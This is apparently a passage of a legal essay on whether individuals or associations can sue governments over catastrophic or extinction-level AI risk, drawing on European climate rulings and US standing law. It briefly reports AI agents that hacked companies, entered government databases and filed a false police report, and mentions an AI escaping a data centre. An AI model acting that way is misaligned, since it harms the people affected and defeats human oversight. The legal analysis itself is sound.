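A better argument is that the building itself attracts danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that rival states would not let one country gain overwhelming power through AI. They proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each state knows that its rivals will sabotage any project that threatens to give it such power. Rivals would start with spying and covert interference, then move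 to open cyberattacks. If those failed, they could bomb the data centres.

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends building large AI data centres in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack on one would not put cities in the line of fire. Someone living near a data centre on the edge of a town could cite that recommendation against the government that approved the site.

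Armed attacks on data centres have already happened. In March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, Amazon announced that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. No neighbours are known to have died. These were general cloud computing sites, and nothing suggests that the attackers wanted to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

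Under the laws of war, a building that makes an effective contribution to military action can be a lawful target. The American government came close to describing xAI's operations in those terms when it tried to end the NAACP's lawsuit. According to Truthout, the government argued that the company supports military operations, and a Pentagon official said the armed forces use versions of Grok for targeting and intelligence. The government was trying to keep the turbines running, but residents could cite the same argument as a reason to worry about living nearby. They would still need to show that the military versions run in Memphis, since the Pentagon may use other data centres.

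A government contesting a claim by people who live near a data centre would cite the Dutch citizens who failed to persuade the UN Human Rights Committee that a cruise missile base had made them victims. The neighbours could answer that those missiles never arrived, but their data centre is already operating and drones have struck other data centres. They would have a much better case if an intelligence agency had warned that an enemy had chosen their site, as Russian officials were warned about schools before the Beslan siege.

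The main difficulty in calling this a catastrophic risk is that an attack on a data centre might kill only a few of the people nearby. A damaged reactor can spread radioactive material over a large area, but a data centre contains computers, batteries and perhaps tanks of diesel for its generators. Suppose, with invented figures, that a particular site has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being hit by a missile, and that a strike would kill 1 in 20 of the people living within 200 metres. Their yearly risk would be 1 in 20,000, half the limit that Britain's safety regulator suggests for the public. Someone five kilometres away would face almost no risk from the strike. The people beside the building could therefore show that they were in much greater danger than the rest of the population.

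If the strike led to nuclear war, the deaths would be on a catastrophic scale, but many of those killed would never have lived near a data centre. If the strike worked as Hendrycks and his co-authors intended, it would stop an AI project that might have endangered everyone.

People who live near a data centre face extra risks from pollution, noise and, if they live very close, an attack on the building. A resident worried about an attack could ask her government to refuse planning permission, improve the site's defences or pay for her to move. If she moved fifty kilometres away, a missile aimed at the data centre would be unlikely to hurt her, but an AI system that had escaped from it could reach her there just as easily.

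## Can an AI safety association claim on behalf of others?

A transplant patient, a laboratory engineer and a neighbour of a data centre would each have to show that AI endangers them in particular, but an association might not have to. In the Swiss climate case, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that four women could not bring a complaint but let their association bring the same one, and the association won.

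The European Court of Human Rights allows associations to bring climate cases even if none of their members is in more danger than the general public. An AI safety group could use the same exception if it applied to AI, but the court created it for climate change and has since refused it to groups fighting toxic waste. In California, four nonprofits are instead claiming that AI companies have already harmed them as organisations, by forcing them to spend resources on one AI crisis after another.

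### The ordinary rule and the climate exception

An association can't fall ill or die, so the Court doesn't accept it as a victim of a breach of the right to life. It usually can't complain on behalf of its members either, because they can bring their own cases. The Court has made exceptions for people who couldn't bring their own. Valentin Câmpeanu, a young Romanian man with HIV and a severe learning disability, died in a psychiatric hospital in 2004 with no family to act for him. In 2014 the Court let a human rights group bring his case, although he had never authorised it to.

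The European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) went much further, because it let an association apply even though its members were alive and able to apply themselves. The judges reasoned that climate cases are expensive and technical, and that people can sometimes bring them only through an association. They also called climate change a "common concern of humankind" and said much of the burden will fall on younger and future generations, who have little influence over today's decisions. Because the damage may be irreversible, they reasoned, states must act in time to protect people whose rights it will affect later. The judges also noted that nearly every state in the Convention system had ratified the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives environmental groups wide access to courts.

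The law professor Birgit Peters, in *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims* (2026), suggests a more practical reason: the Court had just made individual claims so difficult that associations were one of the few routes left.

An association that wants to use this route must:

1. be lawfully established in the country concerned, or have standing to act there;
2. pursue a dedicated purpose, in line with its statutes, of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people in that country;
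3. be "genuinely qualified and representative" to act for people there who face "specific threats or adverse effects of climate change" on their lives, health or well-being.

The judges also consider whether the association is non-profit, what it does in the country, who its members are and how transparent its governance is. They ask whether hearing its claim would serve "the proper administration of justice". The association doesn't have to show that anyone it represents would pass the high-intensity test for individuals.

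The Swiss association met these criteria fairly easily. It had more than 2,000 women members, with an average age of 73, and its statutes committed it to effective climate protection on their behalf. The Swiss courts' refusal to examine the individual women's complaints also counted in its favour. Sefkow-Werner (2025) observes in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* that the Court set a high threshold for the individuals but applied mostly formal criteria to the association. The association could rely largely on its statutes and membership, whereas Ruth Schaub did not qualify as a victim even though she had collapsed in a waiting room.

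### Greenpeace in the Barents Sea

In 2016 Norway granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic, Young Friends of the Earth and six young people complained that the government hadn't properly assessed the effects on the climate first. In October 2025, in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, the European Court of Human Rights again refused to treat any of the six as victims. Three of them were Sámi, an indigenous people whose reindeer herding and fishing depend on a stable climate. The court accepted that warming threatens the Sámi way of life, but not that these three people's hardship was of "high intensity".

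The judges accepted that both organisations could claim, after considering their purposes and the wide range of people they represented. Young Friends of the Earth has several thousand members aged 13 to 25. Greenpeace Nordic isn't a membership organisation, and acts for its supporters, its donors and other affected people in Norway. An AI safety group without formal members could cite this part of the judgment.

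The oil companies had given up all ten licences. The judges held that this didn't defeat the complaint, because people's right to information about a dangerous activity doesn't depend on whether the danger later occurs. Their ruling is more encouraging for a pre-harm claim than the UN Human Rights Committee's decision about cruise missiles that never arrived.

The organisations still lost. The judges said a state must make an adequate and timely assessment before it authorises an activity that could seriously harm people through climate change, but they let Norway postpone the full assessment until a company asked to start production. An AI safety association would want the same duty to apply to training powerful models, but European governments don't license training runs, so there is usually no official decision for the assessment to precede. As in the Swiss case, the Court considered only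 Article 8, so it has yet to uphold a climate association's claim under the right to life.

Three weeks later, in *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*, the Court was less receptive to Global 2000, Austria's largest environmental group, which had asked the Austrian authorities to ban the sale of fossil fuels or do something equally effective. The judges doubted whether the group met the requirement of defending its members' human rights. Commentators disagree about whether the judges denied it standing. Peters says they did, while Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Rights in Climate Cases Before the ECtHR* (2026) says they left the question open. The second reading seems more likely, since even on Peters' account the judges raised the doubt without developing it.

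The complaint failed because the applicants wanted a particular measure. The Convention requires a state to have an overall framework for reducing emissions, but lets the state choose the measures. An AI association would therefore be wiser to complain that its government has no adequate system for controlling dangerous models than to ask for a ban on one kind of model.

### Does the exception extend beyond climate change?

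The judges in the Swiss case tied the exception closely to climate change. They relied on "specific considerations relating to climate change" and thought it right to let associations bring claims "in this specific context".

Less than a year later, five local environmental groups asked for the same treatment in *Cannavacciuolo*, the case about toxic waste around Naples. Their founders, administrators and members all lived in the affected municipalities, and they had spent years lodging complaints and denouncing the dumping. The Court refused to hear them because their members could apply for themselves, as other residents had done, and the case was "plainly not concerned with the issue of climate change". It also saw no other special considerations that would justify an exception.

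*Individual vs. representative applications or environment vs. climate issues* (Sefkow-Werner, 2025) recounts how two judges criticised this distinction between climate change and pollution. Judge Serghides thought that pollution on this scale shared the features that had justified the climate exception, including long-term effects that fall hardest on vulnerable groups. Judge Krenc agreed with excluding the associations, because residents could easily bring their own case, but he wanted the Court to set out clear rules instead of deciding case by case.

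A government defending against an AI claim would cite *Cannavacciuolo* and would probably win on the wording of that judgment. The association would have to persuade the Court that AI, unlike toxic waste, raises the special considerations. The table compares the Court's reasons for the climate exception with the situation for AI.

| Reason for the climate exception | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|
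| The cases are costly and technical | The same is true |
| The harm may be irreversible | The same is true, and extinction is the extreme case |
| Strong evidence shows that people are already dying | Experts disagree, and no AI system has caused deaths on a very large scale |
| States control the causes and have committed themselves to act | Few states control the leading developers, and no treaty sets targets |
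| Much of the burden falls on people with little say | True of children, less clear for later generations |
| National courts often admit associations | Mostly true of environmental groups |

The lack of government commitments on AI may weaken an association's claim as much as the scientific disagreement does. The Swiss judgment relies heavily on the Paris Agreement and on what governments had already accepted about warming. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. An association could use it to show that its government knew of the danger, but the declaration is not legally binding. The Council of Europe, to which the Strasbourg court belongs, also opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024. The treaty deals with assessing and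 reducing risks to human rights, but it leaves states considerable freedom over how they handle private companies and sets no target comparable to the Paris temperature limits.

The argument about later generations doesn't transfer easily from climate change to AI. People who burn coal today get the electricity and leave much of the warming to their grandchildren. But if an AI catastrophe came within ten years, most of the people it killed would be alive today, and many of them can vote. Extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, which some philosophers think would be the greater loss. However, the judges were concerned with people who will live in a state's territory and have rights for it to protect, so their reasoning may not cover people who would never be born.

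An association's best argument is probably that the Court designed the strict rule for individuals and the more generous rule for associations together. Darian Pavli, one of the Court's judges, called association standing "the other side of the 'victim status' coin", as quoted in Verfassungsblog. If the Court applied the high-intensity test to AI but denied associations standing, even an obvious government failure might never reach a judge, the outcome the Court said it wanted to avoid. Krenc's opinion also helps, since nobody has as easy an individual claim about AI as the Italian residents had.

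The Court could avoid this difficulty by applying its older rules to both individuals and associations. That would be consistent, but it would leave most claimants without a forum for their claims.

Some critics of the exception might want it to stay narrow. Kınık, in *The ECtHR's Take on Victim Status and its Recent Climate Change Cases*, points out that the Court admits organisations, which can't suffer actual harm, while excluding people who can show it. She doubts that this helps prevent an *actio popularis*. She would admit more individuals, but a court that shared her doubts could just as easily admit fewer associations.

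### Three AI safety groups

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI, a London nonprofit, lobbies politicians for binding rules on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Pause IA is a French group with much the same aims as PauseAI.

PauseAI should satisfy the requirement of being lawfully established in the Netherlands, ControlAI in the United Kingdom and Pause IA in France. Each could complain about its own country.

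Each would have to go to its national courts first, and PauseAI probably has the best prospects there. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled for Urgenda, an environmental foundation, and ordered the government to cut emissions on the basis of Articles 2 and 8. The judges said it didn't matter whether Urgenda could itself apply to Strasbourg, because Dutch law let it defend the interests of people in the Netherlands. The Netherlands has since tightened its rules on who may bring such cases, but a foundation can still do so if it is representative enough.

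Only victims can bring claims under Britain's Human Rights Act. The European Court of Human Rights allowed the Swiss association to claim as a representative of other people, not as a victim. A British judge who read the Act literally could therefore reject a similar claim by ControlAI. ControlAI might then do better at the European Court, which considers whether the people concerned had access to a court at home.

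All three could have trouble meeting the requirement of a human rights purpose, because they campaign mainly for safer AI and stricter regulation. Global 2000's experience suggests that working for the public good may not be enough. A group could amend its statutes to say that it defends the right to life of people in its country against dangers from AI. A government would object that the amendment was made to get into court, but that objection may not carry much weight, because the Swiss association was founded in 2016, with help from Greenpeace, and began its legal action within months.

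PauseAI is a foundation, and under Dutch law a foundation can't have members. After *Greenpeace Nordic*, a lack of members doesn't necessarily defeat a claim, but Greenpeace had been active for decades and applied alongside a youth group with thousands of members. PauseAI would have to show who its supporters are and how many live in the Netherlands. Pause IA is an association under French law and can have members, so it could document its support more easily. More than 100 British parliamentarians have backed ControlAI's campaign, which is good evidence of influence but doesn't show that ControlAI represents the people in danger.

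The association would find it hardest to prove that those people face "specific threats". The phrase could mean threats that single out certain people, or threats that the association can describe in some detail, such as heatwaves or floods, however many people they affect. The second meaning fits *Greenpeace Nordic* better, because the judges accepted organisations that represented a large part of the public and asked only whether those people could "arguably claim" to face specific threats. On this reading, an AI group could describe how someone might use a model to start an epidemic and explain what its government had failed to do about it.

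But the Court also said in the Swiss case that it can't accept an abstract complaint about a general decline in living conditions without considering the effect on a particular person or group. An AI group could respond by recruiting people who are more vulnerable than most. An association of transplant patients and others with weakened immunity would resemble the Swiss association of older women much more than PauseAI does. Its members wouldn't each have to pass the high-intensity test, so the weaknesses in their individual claims would matter less.

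But for extinction-level risk, transplant patients are no more representative than anyone else, so the association would have to rely on the broader reading of "specific threats".

### The lawsuit in San Francisco

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued five AI developers in San Francisco Superior Court. Public Citizen is a long-established consumer group, and Heat Initiative works on children's safety online. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the defendants as Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities, and two SpaceX entities.

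The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The freeze would last until the companies could prove that the technology was under human control (UA.News, *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, citing Al Jazeera).

They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny reports that they object to five practices, including the development of superintelligence and "recursive self-improvement", in which companies use AI to build more capable AI. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with a community's health, safety or property.

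This part of the case doesn't depend entirely on a future catastrophe. A press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* refers to AI agents that hacked private companies, got into government databases and submitted a false police report. A judge could find that some of these incidents were unlawful without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. But a judge is likely to want more evidence for a remedy that would do more harm to the companies, and may not think a few hacking incidents are enough to justify freezing five companies' research.

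No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and no ruling has come to light since.

### Can staff time count as an injury?

California used to let anyone sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public, which was close to an *actio popularis*. Voters ended this in 2004. A private claimant must now have lost money or property as a result of the practice it challenges. The state's supreme court held in 2009 that an association cannot rely on its members' losses.

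The four nonprofits therefore need a loss of their own. According to UA.News, they say they have to devote resources to nearly daily crises caused by the rapid development of AI. This would be an expense they have already incurred rather than a harm they fear in the future.

The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened to drop doctors who referred patients to providers outside its network. The association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and helping doctors respond. The court held that staff time has economic value, so an organisation can lose money or property by diverting it. This applies only if the organisation was responding to a threat to a genuine mission it already had, and time or money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

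The United States Supreme Court took a stricter view a year later in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Medical groups opposed to abortion wanted to reverse decisions that had made the drug mifepristone easier to get. They said they had spent money on studies, petitions and public campaigns against those decisions. The Court unanimously held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against what it opposes.

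The two courts applied different law. The US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court derives its rules on injury from that limit. California's constitution has no equivalent clause, so the state can decide who may sue under its statutes. The choice of court therefore matters a great deal to the nonprofits. If the companies moved the case to federal court and then showed that the groups lacked standing there, the federal judge would normally have to send it back to San Francisco.

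*Aetna* doesn't guarantee that the nonprofits will succeed. The companies can argue that The Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn people about AI, so responding to AI incidents is its ordinary work. Heat Initiative may have a better answer if it can show that it moved staff from other child safety work to deal with AI. Each group would also have to connect its spending to particular companies, which may be difficult if it was responding to news about the whole industry. Timesheets showing what employees did after a particular incident would help more than a general statement about daily crises.

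A European association could gain little in a right-to-life claim by arguing from the money it has spent. ControlAI's campaign spending, for example, does not threaten anyone's life, and the Strasbourg judges would instead ask whom ControlAI represents.

### Do more members make a stronger claim?

American federal law offers another route, closer to the one in Strasbourg. An association can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone. A larger association may seem more likely to succeed, because it is more likely to include somebody who will be harmed.

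A large membership helped the environmental group in *NRDC v. EPA*, a 2006 case about an ozone-depleting chemical. Suppose an association has 500,000 members, and each has a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting skin cancer because of a government decision. The expected number of cases is 500,000 ÷ 200,000, or 2.5. If the members' risks are independent, the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about 92%, where *p* is each member's risk and *N* is the number of members.

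Now suppose that each member has the same 1 in 200,000 chance of dying, but in an AI catastrophe that would kill all 500,000 members. The expected number of deaths is still 2.5, but the chance that at least one member dies is only 1 in 200,000, because either all of them die or none do.

| Number of members | Chance that at least one is harmed, if the risks are independent | Chance that at least one is harmed, if all die or none does |
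|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| 100,000 | 39% | 0.0005% |
| 500,000 | 92% | 0.0005% |

The association could argue for a much higher probability, such as the 10% that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has suggested. The last column would then show 10% in every row. The danger would be far more serious, but recruiting members would still not change the probability.

Many catastrophes would fall between these two cases. Let *q* be the chance that an AI-enabled epidemic happens and *s* the share of the population it would kill. If it strikes people at random, the chance that an association of *N* people loses at least one member is *q* × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*]. With *q* at 1 in 1,000 and *s* at 1 in 50, one person's risk is 1 in 50,000. The chance of losing at least one member is about 1 in 1,150 for an association of 100 people and almost exactly 1 in 1,000 for an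 association of 1,000. Adding more members can't raise it above 1 in 1,000, because nobody dies unless the epidemic happens.

Federal judges have become less willing to accept this kind of argument since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Summers*. The Strasbourg court doesn't require an association to identify a victim among its members. It accepted both the Swiss women's association, which had about 2,000 members, and Greenpeace Nordic, which had none. A large membership in the Netherlands would help PauseAI show that it speaks for people there, but it wouldn't give the judges better evidence that an AI catastrophe was coming.

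## If everyone is equally at risk, can anyone be a victim?

When a danger would kill everyone, an association can't improve its case by recruiting, and an individual can't improve hers with medical records. This suggests a simple argument that nobody could ever bring a claim about extinction-level risk:

1. Only a person whom the state's failure affects personally can be a victim.
2. Extinction-level risk affects everybody alike.
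3. So before the catastrophe, it affects nobody personally.
4. After the catastrophe, nobody is left to sue.
5. So nobody can ever claim.

Individuals who apply to the European Court of Human Rights have to show that they are personally affected, although other courts have different rules. Extinction would also affect everyone more or less alike. A few people might survive longer in a bunker, but that would hardly make the rest of humanity specially affected.

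The claim that nobody would be left to sue holds only if no smaller disaster comes first. If one does, relatives of the people it kills could go to court in the ordinary way. Survivors of a near miss might also have a claim. But a catastrophe might come without either warning.

The argument's weak point is that "it affects everybody alike" implies "it affects nobody personally" only if "personally" means "more than other people".

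### Grave danger or greater danger?

If a judge reads "personally affected" as an absolute test, an applicant qualifies when her risk of death, *r*, is at least some threshold *t*, however much risk other people face. If the judge reads it as a comparative test, the applicant qualifies only when her risk is much higher than other people's, meaning that *r*/*m* is at least *k*, where *m* is the average risk in the population and *k* is a number greater than 1.

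Suppose a country has a million people, and anyone who lives below a badly built dam has a 1 in 100 chance of drowning each year. Nobody else is in danger.

| People living below the dam | Risk to each of them | Average risk in the country | How many times the average | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 2 | 5,000 |
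| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 10,000 |

On the absolute reading, if a 1 in 100 risk is grave enough, everyone below the dam is a victim in all three rows. On the comparative reading, with *k* set at 10, the thousand people in the first row could sue, but nobody could in the other two. The government could then defeat their claim by putting everyone else in the same danger, which is a very odd result for a rule about the right to life.

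A court worried about its caseload might still like the comparative reading, since it limits how many people can qualify as victims. However dangerous the country becomes, no more than 1/*k* of the population can face *k* times the average risk, because if more people did, the average would be higher. If *k* is 10, at most one person in ten can qualify. Under an absolute threshold, everyone could qualify if the country became dangerous enough.

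### Which reading did the Strasbourg judges adopt?

Parts of the Swiss climate judgment fit the absolute reading. The European Court of Human Rights wrote that "everyone may be, one way or another and to some degree, directly affected" by climate change, or at real risk of it. The Court therefore accepted that a universal danger can affect people directly. It also repeated that a victim need not be personally targeted, and that the class of people affected by a general measure "may indeed be very broad". The high-intensity test mentions only the applicant's own risk.

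But the judges wrote the test because they feared the absolute reading. They rejected a class of victims that would include virtually everybody and said they would rely on "distinguishing criteria" instead. The test's wording is mostly absolute but the judges' reasons for it are comparative, so a lawyer for an AI claimant would quote the wording and the government would quote the reasons.

The judges didn't have to choose between the two readings in a climate case. They said warming affects people "in varying ways and to varying degrees", so even a strict comparison might leave somebody able to claim, perhaps Mex Müllner, the Austrian who can't walk in the heat. The same comparison would leave nobody able to claim over extinction-level risk. The judges wanted to avoid admitting everybody while still letting courts review obvious government failures. They could balance these aims in the Swiss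 case, but with extinction-level risk they would have to give one up.

Sefkow-Werner thinks the Court confused dangers that affect everyone's human rights with matters of public concern. A judge can still examine what such a danger does to the person in court, whereas a complaint about a matter of public concern calls for an abstract review of policy. In *Victims in Climate Litigation*, the climate law professor Benoit Mayer (2026) similarly argues that, strictly speaking, a claim is an *actio popularis* only if somebody brings it solely in the public interest. A woman who complains that her government is failing to protect her own life is not bringing such a claim, even if her neighbours could complain too.

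Tim Eicke, the British judge who dissented in the Swiss case, thought no individual could ever pass the high-intensity test in a climate case, Sefkow-Werner reports. He wrote that the majority had chosen "the worst of both worlds" by rejecting these four women while insisting that somebody else might pass. The exception for associations, he argued, makes sense only if individuals cannot bring claims themselves. His criticism would have less force in a case about extinction, where a comparative test would clearly exclude everyone.

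Mayer himself would limit claims by causation instead of comparison. He argues that nobody is legally a victim of a state's failure to cut emissions, because one state's emissions add only slightly to a global total, which makes harmful weather somewhat more likely. AI may be different, because a single company could conceivably cause a catastrophe with a single model. The chain from a government's failure to regulate that company to somebody's death might be much shorter in the country where the company works, and if so, everyone there would satisfy Mayer's test. His objection would still apply to a country with no leading developer, since its rules might make almost no difference to the danger.

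### Precedents against a comparative rule

In *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), a group of law students challenged a surcharge on rail freight, saying it would discourage recycling and increase litter in the parks they used around Washington. Anyone who used those parks could have said the same. The United States Supreme Court let them sue, because otherwise "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody." This is almost a direct reply to the argument that nobody can be a victim of a risk everyone shares. The Court has since described *SCRAP* as at the very outer limit of the law, but mainly because the link between freight rates and litter was so weak.

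*FEC v. Akins* (1998) concerned voters who wanted a lobbying group to disclose its finances. The information would have been as useful to millions of other voters, but the Supreme Court held that a concrete harm can count even if many people share it, as when an accident injures large numbers of people. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented because he thought the voters' lack of information was one undivided grievance belonging to the whole public. He agreed about the accident, though, writing that if two people each burn an arm, they are still different arms. By that reasoning, even a judge as strict as Scalia could accept that each person killed in an AI catastrophe would suffer a separate harm.

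The majority in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) held that the state's interest in the case was no smaller because others shared the risks of climate change. But Massachusetts could also point to the loss of its own coastline. Chief Justice John Roberts, one of four dissenters, thought the concept of global warming, a harm to humanity at large, seemed inconsistent with the need for a particularised injury. The Court might well adopt his view today.

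The Supreme Court has also rejected the idea that somebody must always be able to sue. In *Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War* (1974), citizens objected that some members of Congress also held commissions in the military reserve. The Court replied that even if nobody else could sue, that was no reason to let these citizens do so. However, they complained only that the government was breaking the Constitution. The American cases are fairly consistent if we distinguish a shared grievance about lawbreaking from a shared physical injury, such as death. So it is hard to see why Tamlyn Hunt should have had to show that AI would affect him differently from other Hawaiians, at least if he had complained mainly about being killed.

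Germany's constitutional court rejected the comparative rule in its climate order of March 2021. The complainants, many of them young, said that German law allowed such high emissions until 2030 that they would face drastic restrictions on their freedom afterwards. The judges held that these restrictions could affect the complainants individually even though they would fall on virtually everyone then living in Germany. They also let the complainants sue straight away, because the damage might be irreversible and a later complaint futile.

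A commentary published on the German environmental website Sonnenseite calls this a break with the previous logic of German law, although the same court had not raised the objection in the collider case eleven years earlier. The climate ruling is also nearly the reverse of the Swiss one, because the German judges heard the individuals and turned away two environmental associations.

Their reasoning about futility fits extinction-level risk very well, since nobody would be left to complain afterwards. But in the climate case, the future restrictions were already built into a statute, and scientists could estimate how much of the remaining carbon budget it would use up. An AI catastrophe isn't built into any statute in the same way.

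Some courts have gone further. Mayer notes that Montana's supreme court entertained the idea that every resident might be able to challenge the state's climate policy, and that the Brussels Court of Appeal suggested that victim status could extend to "each individual on the planet".

### A precedent about clementines

The main authority for a comparative rule is *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a European Court of Justice case. In 1961 the German government wanted to reduce the duty on clementines from outside the Community, but the European Commission refused permission. Plaumann, a German importer who paid the duty, challenged the refusal. The court held that a private party could challenge a decision addressed to somebody else only if the decision affected it because of attributes or circumstances that differentiated it "from all other persons". Plaumann's challenge failed because the decision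 affected it as a clementine importer, and anyone could go into that trade.

Under this test, an applicant has to stand out almost as clearly as if the decision had named her, so being in more danger than most people is not enough. In *Carvalho v Parliament* (2021), families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji asked the same court to annul EU climate laws that they considered too weak. The judges accepted that climate change was likely to affect everyone in some way, as Mayer records, but held that the laws were not of "individual concern" to these families. A request to annul the AI Act because it did too little about extinction would fail for the same reason.

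A government could cite both cases in Strasbourg, but they would be weak support. The requirement of "individual concern" appears in the EU treaties but not in the European Convention. The EU court also justifies its strictness partly on the ground that people can sue in their national courts, which can refer questions about EU law to it. The Strasbourg court can't use that justification, because applicants come to it only after the national courts have turned them away.

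### When secrecy would leave nobody able to sue

The Strasbourg court has already faced a rule that would have left everybody without a claim. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers complained about a law that let the authorities open letters and tap telephones without telling the people concerned. None of them could show that the authorities had tapped their telephones. The judges accepted them as victims anyway, because otherwise a state could take away the right to complain by keeping its surveillance secret. The lawyers still lost, because the judges found that the law had enough safeguards.

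Roman Zakharov, the editor of a Russian publishing company, complained that mobile phone networks had to install equipment that let the security services listen to calls. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights settled the conditions for such claims, and its *Potential victims* summarises them. If a surveillance law covers every user of a communications service and there is no effective national remedy, any user can claim to be a victim. If there is an effective remedy, applicants must show that something about their own situation puts them at risk.

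*Zakharov* is strong evidence that the Strasbourg Court does not generally require applicants to show that they are at greater risk than others, because Zakharov would have lost if he had been compared with other phone users. The Court was equally lenient in *Colon v. the Netherlands* (2012), which concerned an area of central Amsterdam where the police could search anyone. It treated the applicant as a potential victim because he might reasonably want to go there, as might many of the city's residents.

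Extinction is a fairly close parallel to secret surveillance. Under the ordinary rule, nobody could ever complain about surveillance because nobody could find out about it, or about extinction because there would be no people and no court. If anything, the case for an exception is stronger for extinction, since journalists and former spies sometimes expose surveillance later. The Court also made an exception for people facing extradition because the suffering they feared was serious and irreparable.

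AI risk differs from secret surveillance in two ways, though. A state that spies on people creates the secrecy that stops them from suing, and would benefit from it. If an AI catastrophe left no court to hear claims, a government that had failed to regulate AI would not have planned that outcome. The judges in *Klass* could also decide largely by reading a statute and examining its safeguards, without predicting anything. An AI claimant would be asking the court both to relax its rules on who counts as a victim and to accept a disputed forecast, which is probably too large a step for a court that calls its own role reactive.

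A claimant could ask for a narrower exception. She would have to show that the danger is credible and grave, that the harm would make any later claim impossible, and that the national courts offer no effective review. Complaints about ordinary dangers, such as bad roads or polluted rivers, would not qualify because those dangers do not make later claims impossible. The exception is a natural extension of *Zakharov*, but no court has adopted it.

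### Should voters deal with a danger to everyone?

In a 1983 essay, before he joined the Supreme Court, Scalia gave the classic defence of keeping such claims out of court. He argued that judges are there to protect individuals and minorities against the majority, which can protect itself at elections. A danger to everyone is also a danger to the majority, so people who are frightened of AI can vote for politicians who promise to control it. Voters may also decide that new medicines or a stronger army are worth some risk, and a judge who hears from one applicant and one government is badly placed to overrule them.

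Several governments made this argument in the Swiss climate case. Ireland said that the European Court of Human Rights should not make law in a way that bypassed the democratic process, and Norway said that the court was not a supervisor of society-wide policy. Switzerland had a particularly good example, because its voters had rejected a new climate law in a referendum. The judges agreed that national authorities have a democratic legitimacy that an international court lacks, but answered that a policy becomes a matter of law as well as politics once it affects somebody's Convention rights. The Swiss government was not persuaded, and in August 2024 it rejected any wider standing for associations in climate cases, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*.

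The democratic argument assumes that voters know about the danger. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*, Florida's attorney general has cited reports of tens of thousands of security incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, although the public had heard of only a handful. If those reports are right, people have been judging the technology without most of the evidence. This is a good reason for a court to order disclosure, as the Norwegian divers' case suggests it could, but a weaker reason for it to decide how safe AI should be, since informed voters could decide that themselves.

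Voters in Lisbon have no say over a company in California, which weakens the case for leaving AI risk to voters. But a judge in Lisbon has no say over it either, so this does little to strengthen the case for judges. The most a court could do is tell the government to do more abroad. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its climate order that the state's duty to protect life requires it to seek international solutions, for example through negotiations and treaties. A claimant in an AI case could ask for something similar.

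Elections also work partly by letting voters correct mistakes. Voters who regret a tax cut can reverse it four years later, but they can't reverse extinction. Scalia's argument doesn't resolve this problem, because it depends on the majority surviving to change its mind.

The other common fear is that if everyone in Britain were a victim, 69 million people could apply. But their complaints would be identical, and the Strasbourg court already has a way to handle identical complaints. In *Broniowski v Poland* (2004), it used one man's case to address a failure that affected nearly 80,000 people who had lost property after the Second World War. One judgment about AI could likewise resolve the other complaints. Mayer mentions a more philosophical worry about climate cases, that if everyone is a victim, nobody is left to be responsible. This hardly applies to AI, because very few people train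 frontier models, whereas most people burn fuel.

Letting everyone at risk bring a case need not turn judges into regulators, because they can still defer to the government when they decide it. In the German climate case, the judges let the complainants argue that the state was failing to protect their lives, then rejected the argument because the legislature had not chosen a plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate policy. But they upheld the complaint about future freedom and made parliament write new targets. A defender of the rule against such cases could fairly say that this shows how letting everyone sue leads judges to interfere in policy.

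On balance, the democratic argument is a good reason for judges not to choose a country's AI policy, but a much weaker reason for them to refuse to ask whether the government has examined the danger at all.

### Legal systems where somebody can claim for everyone

The universality argument depends on a rule that only victims can claim, and many legal systems don't have one.

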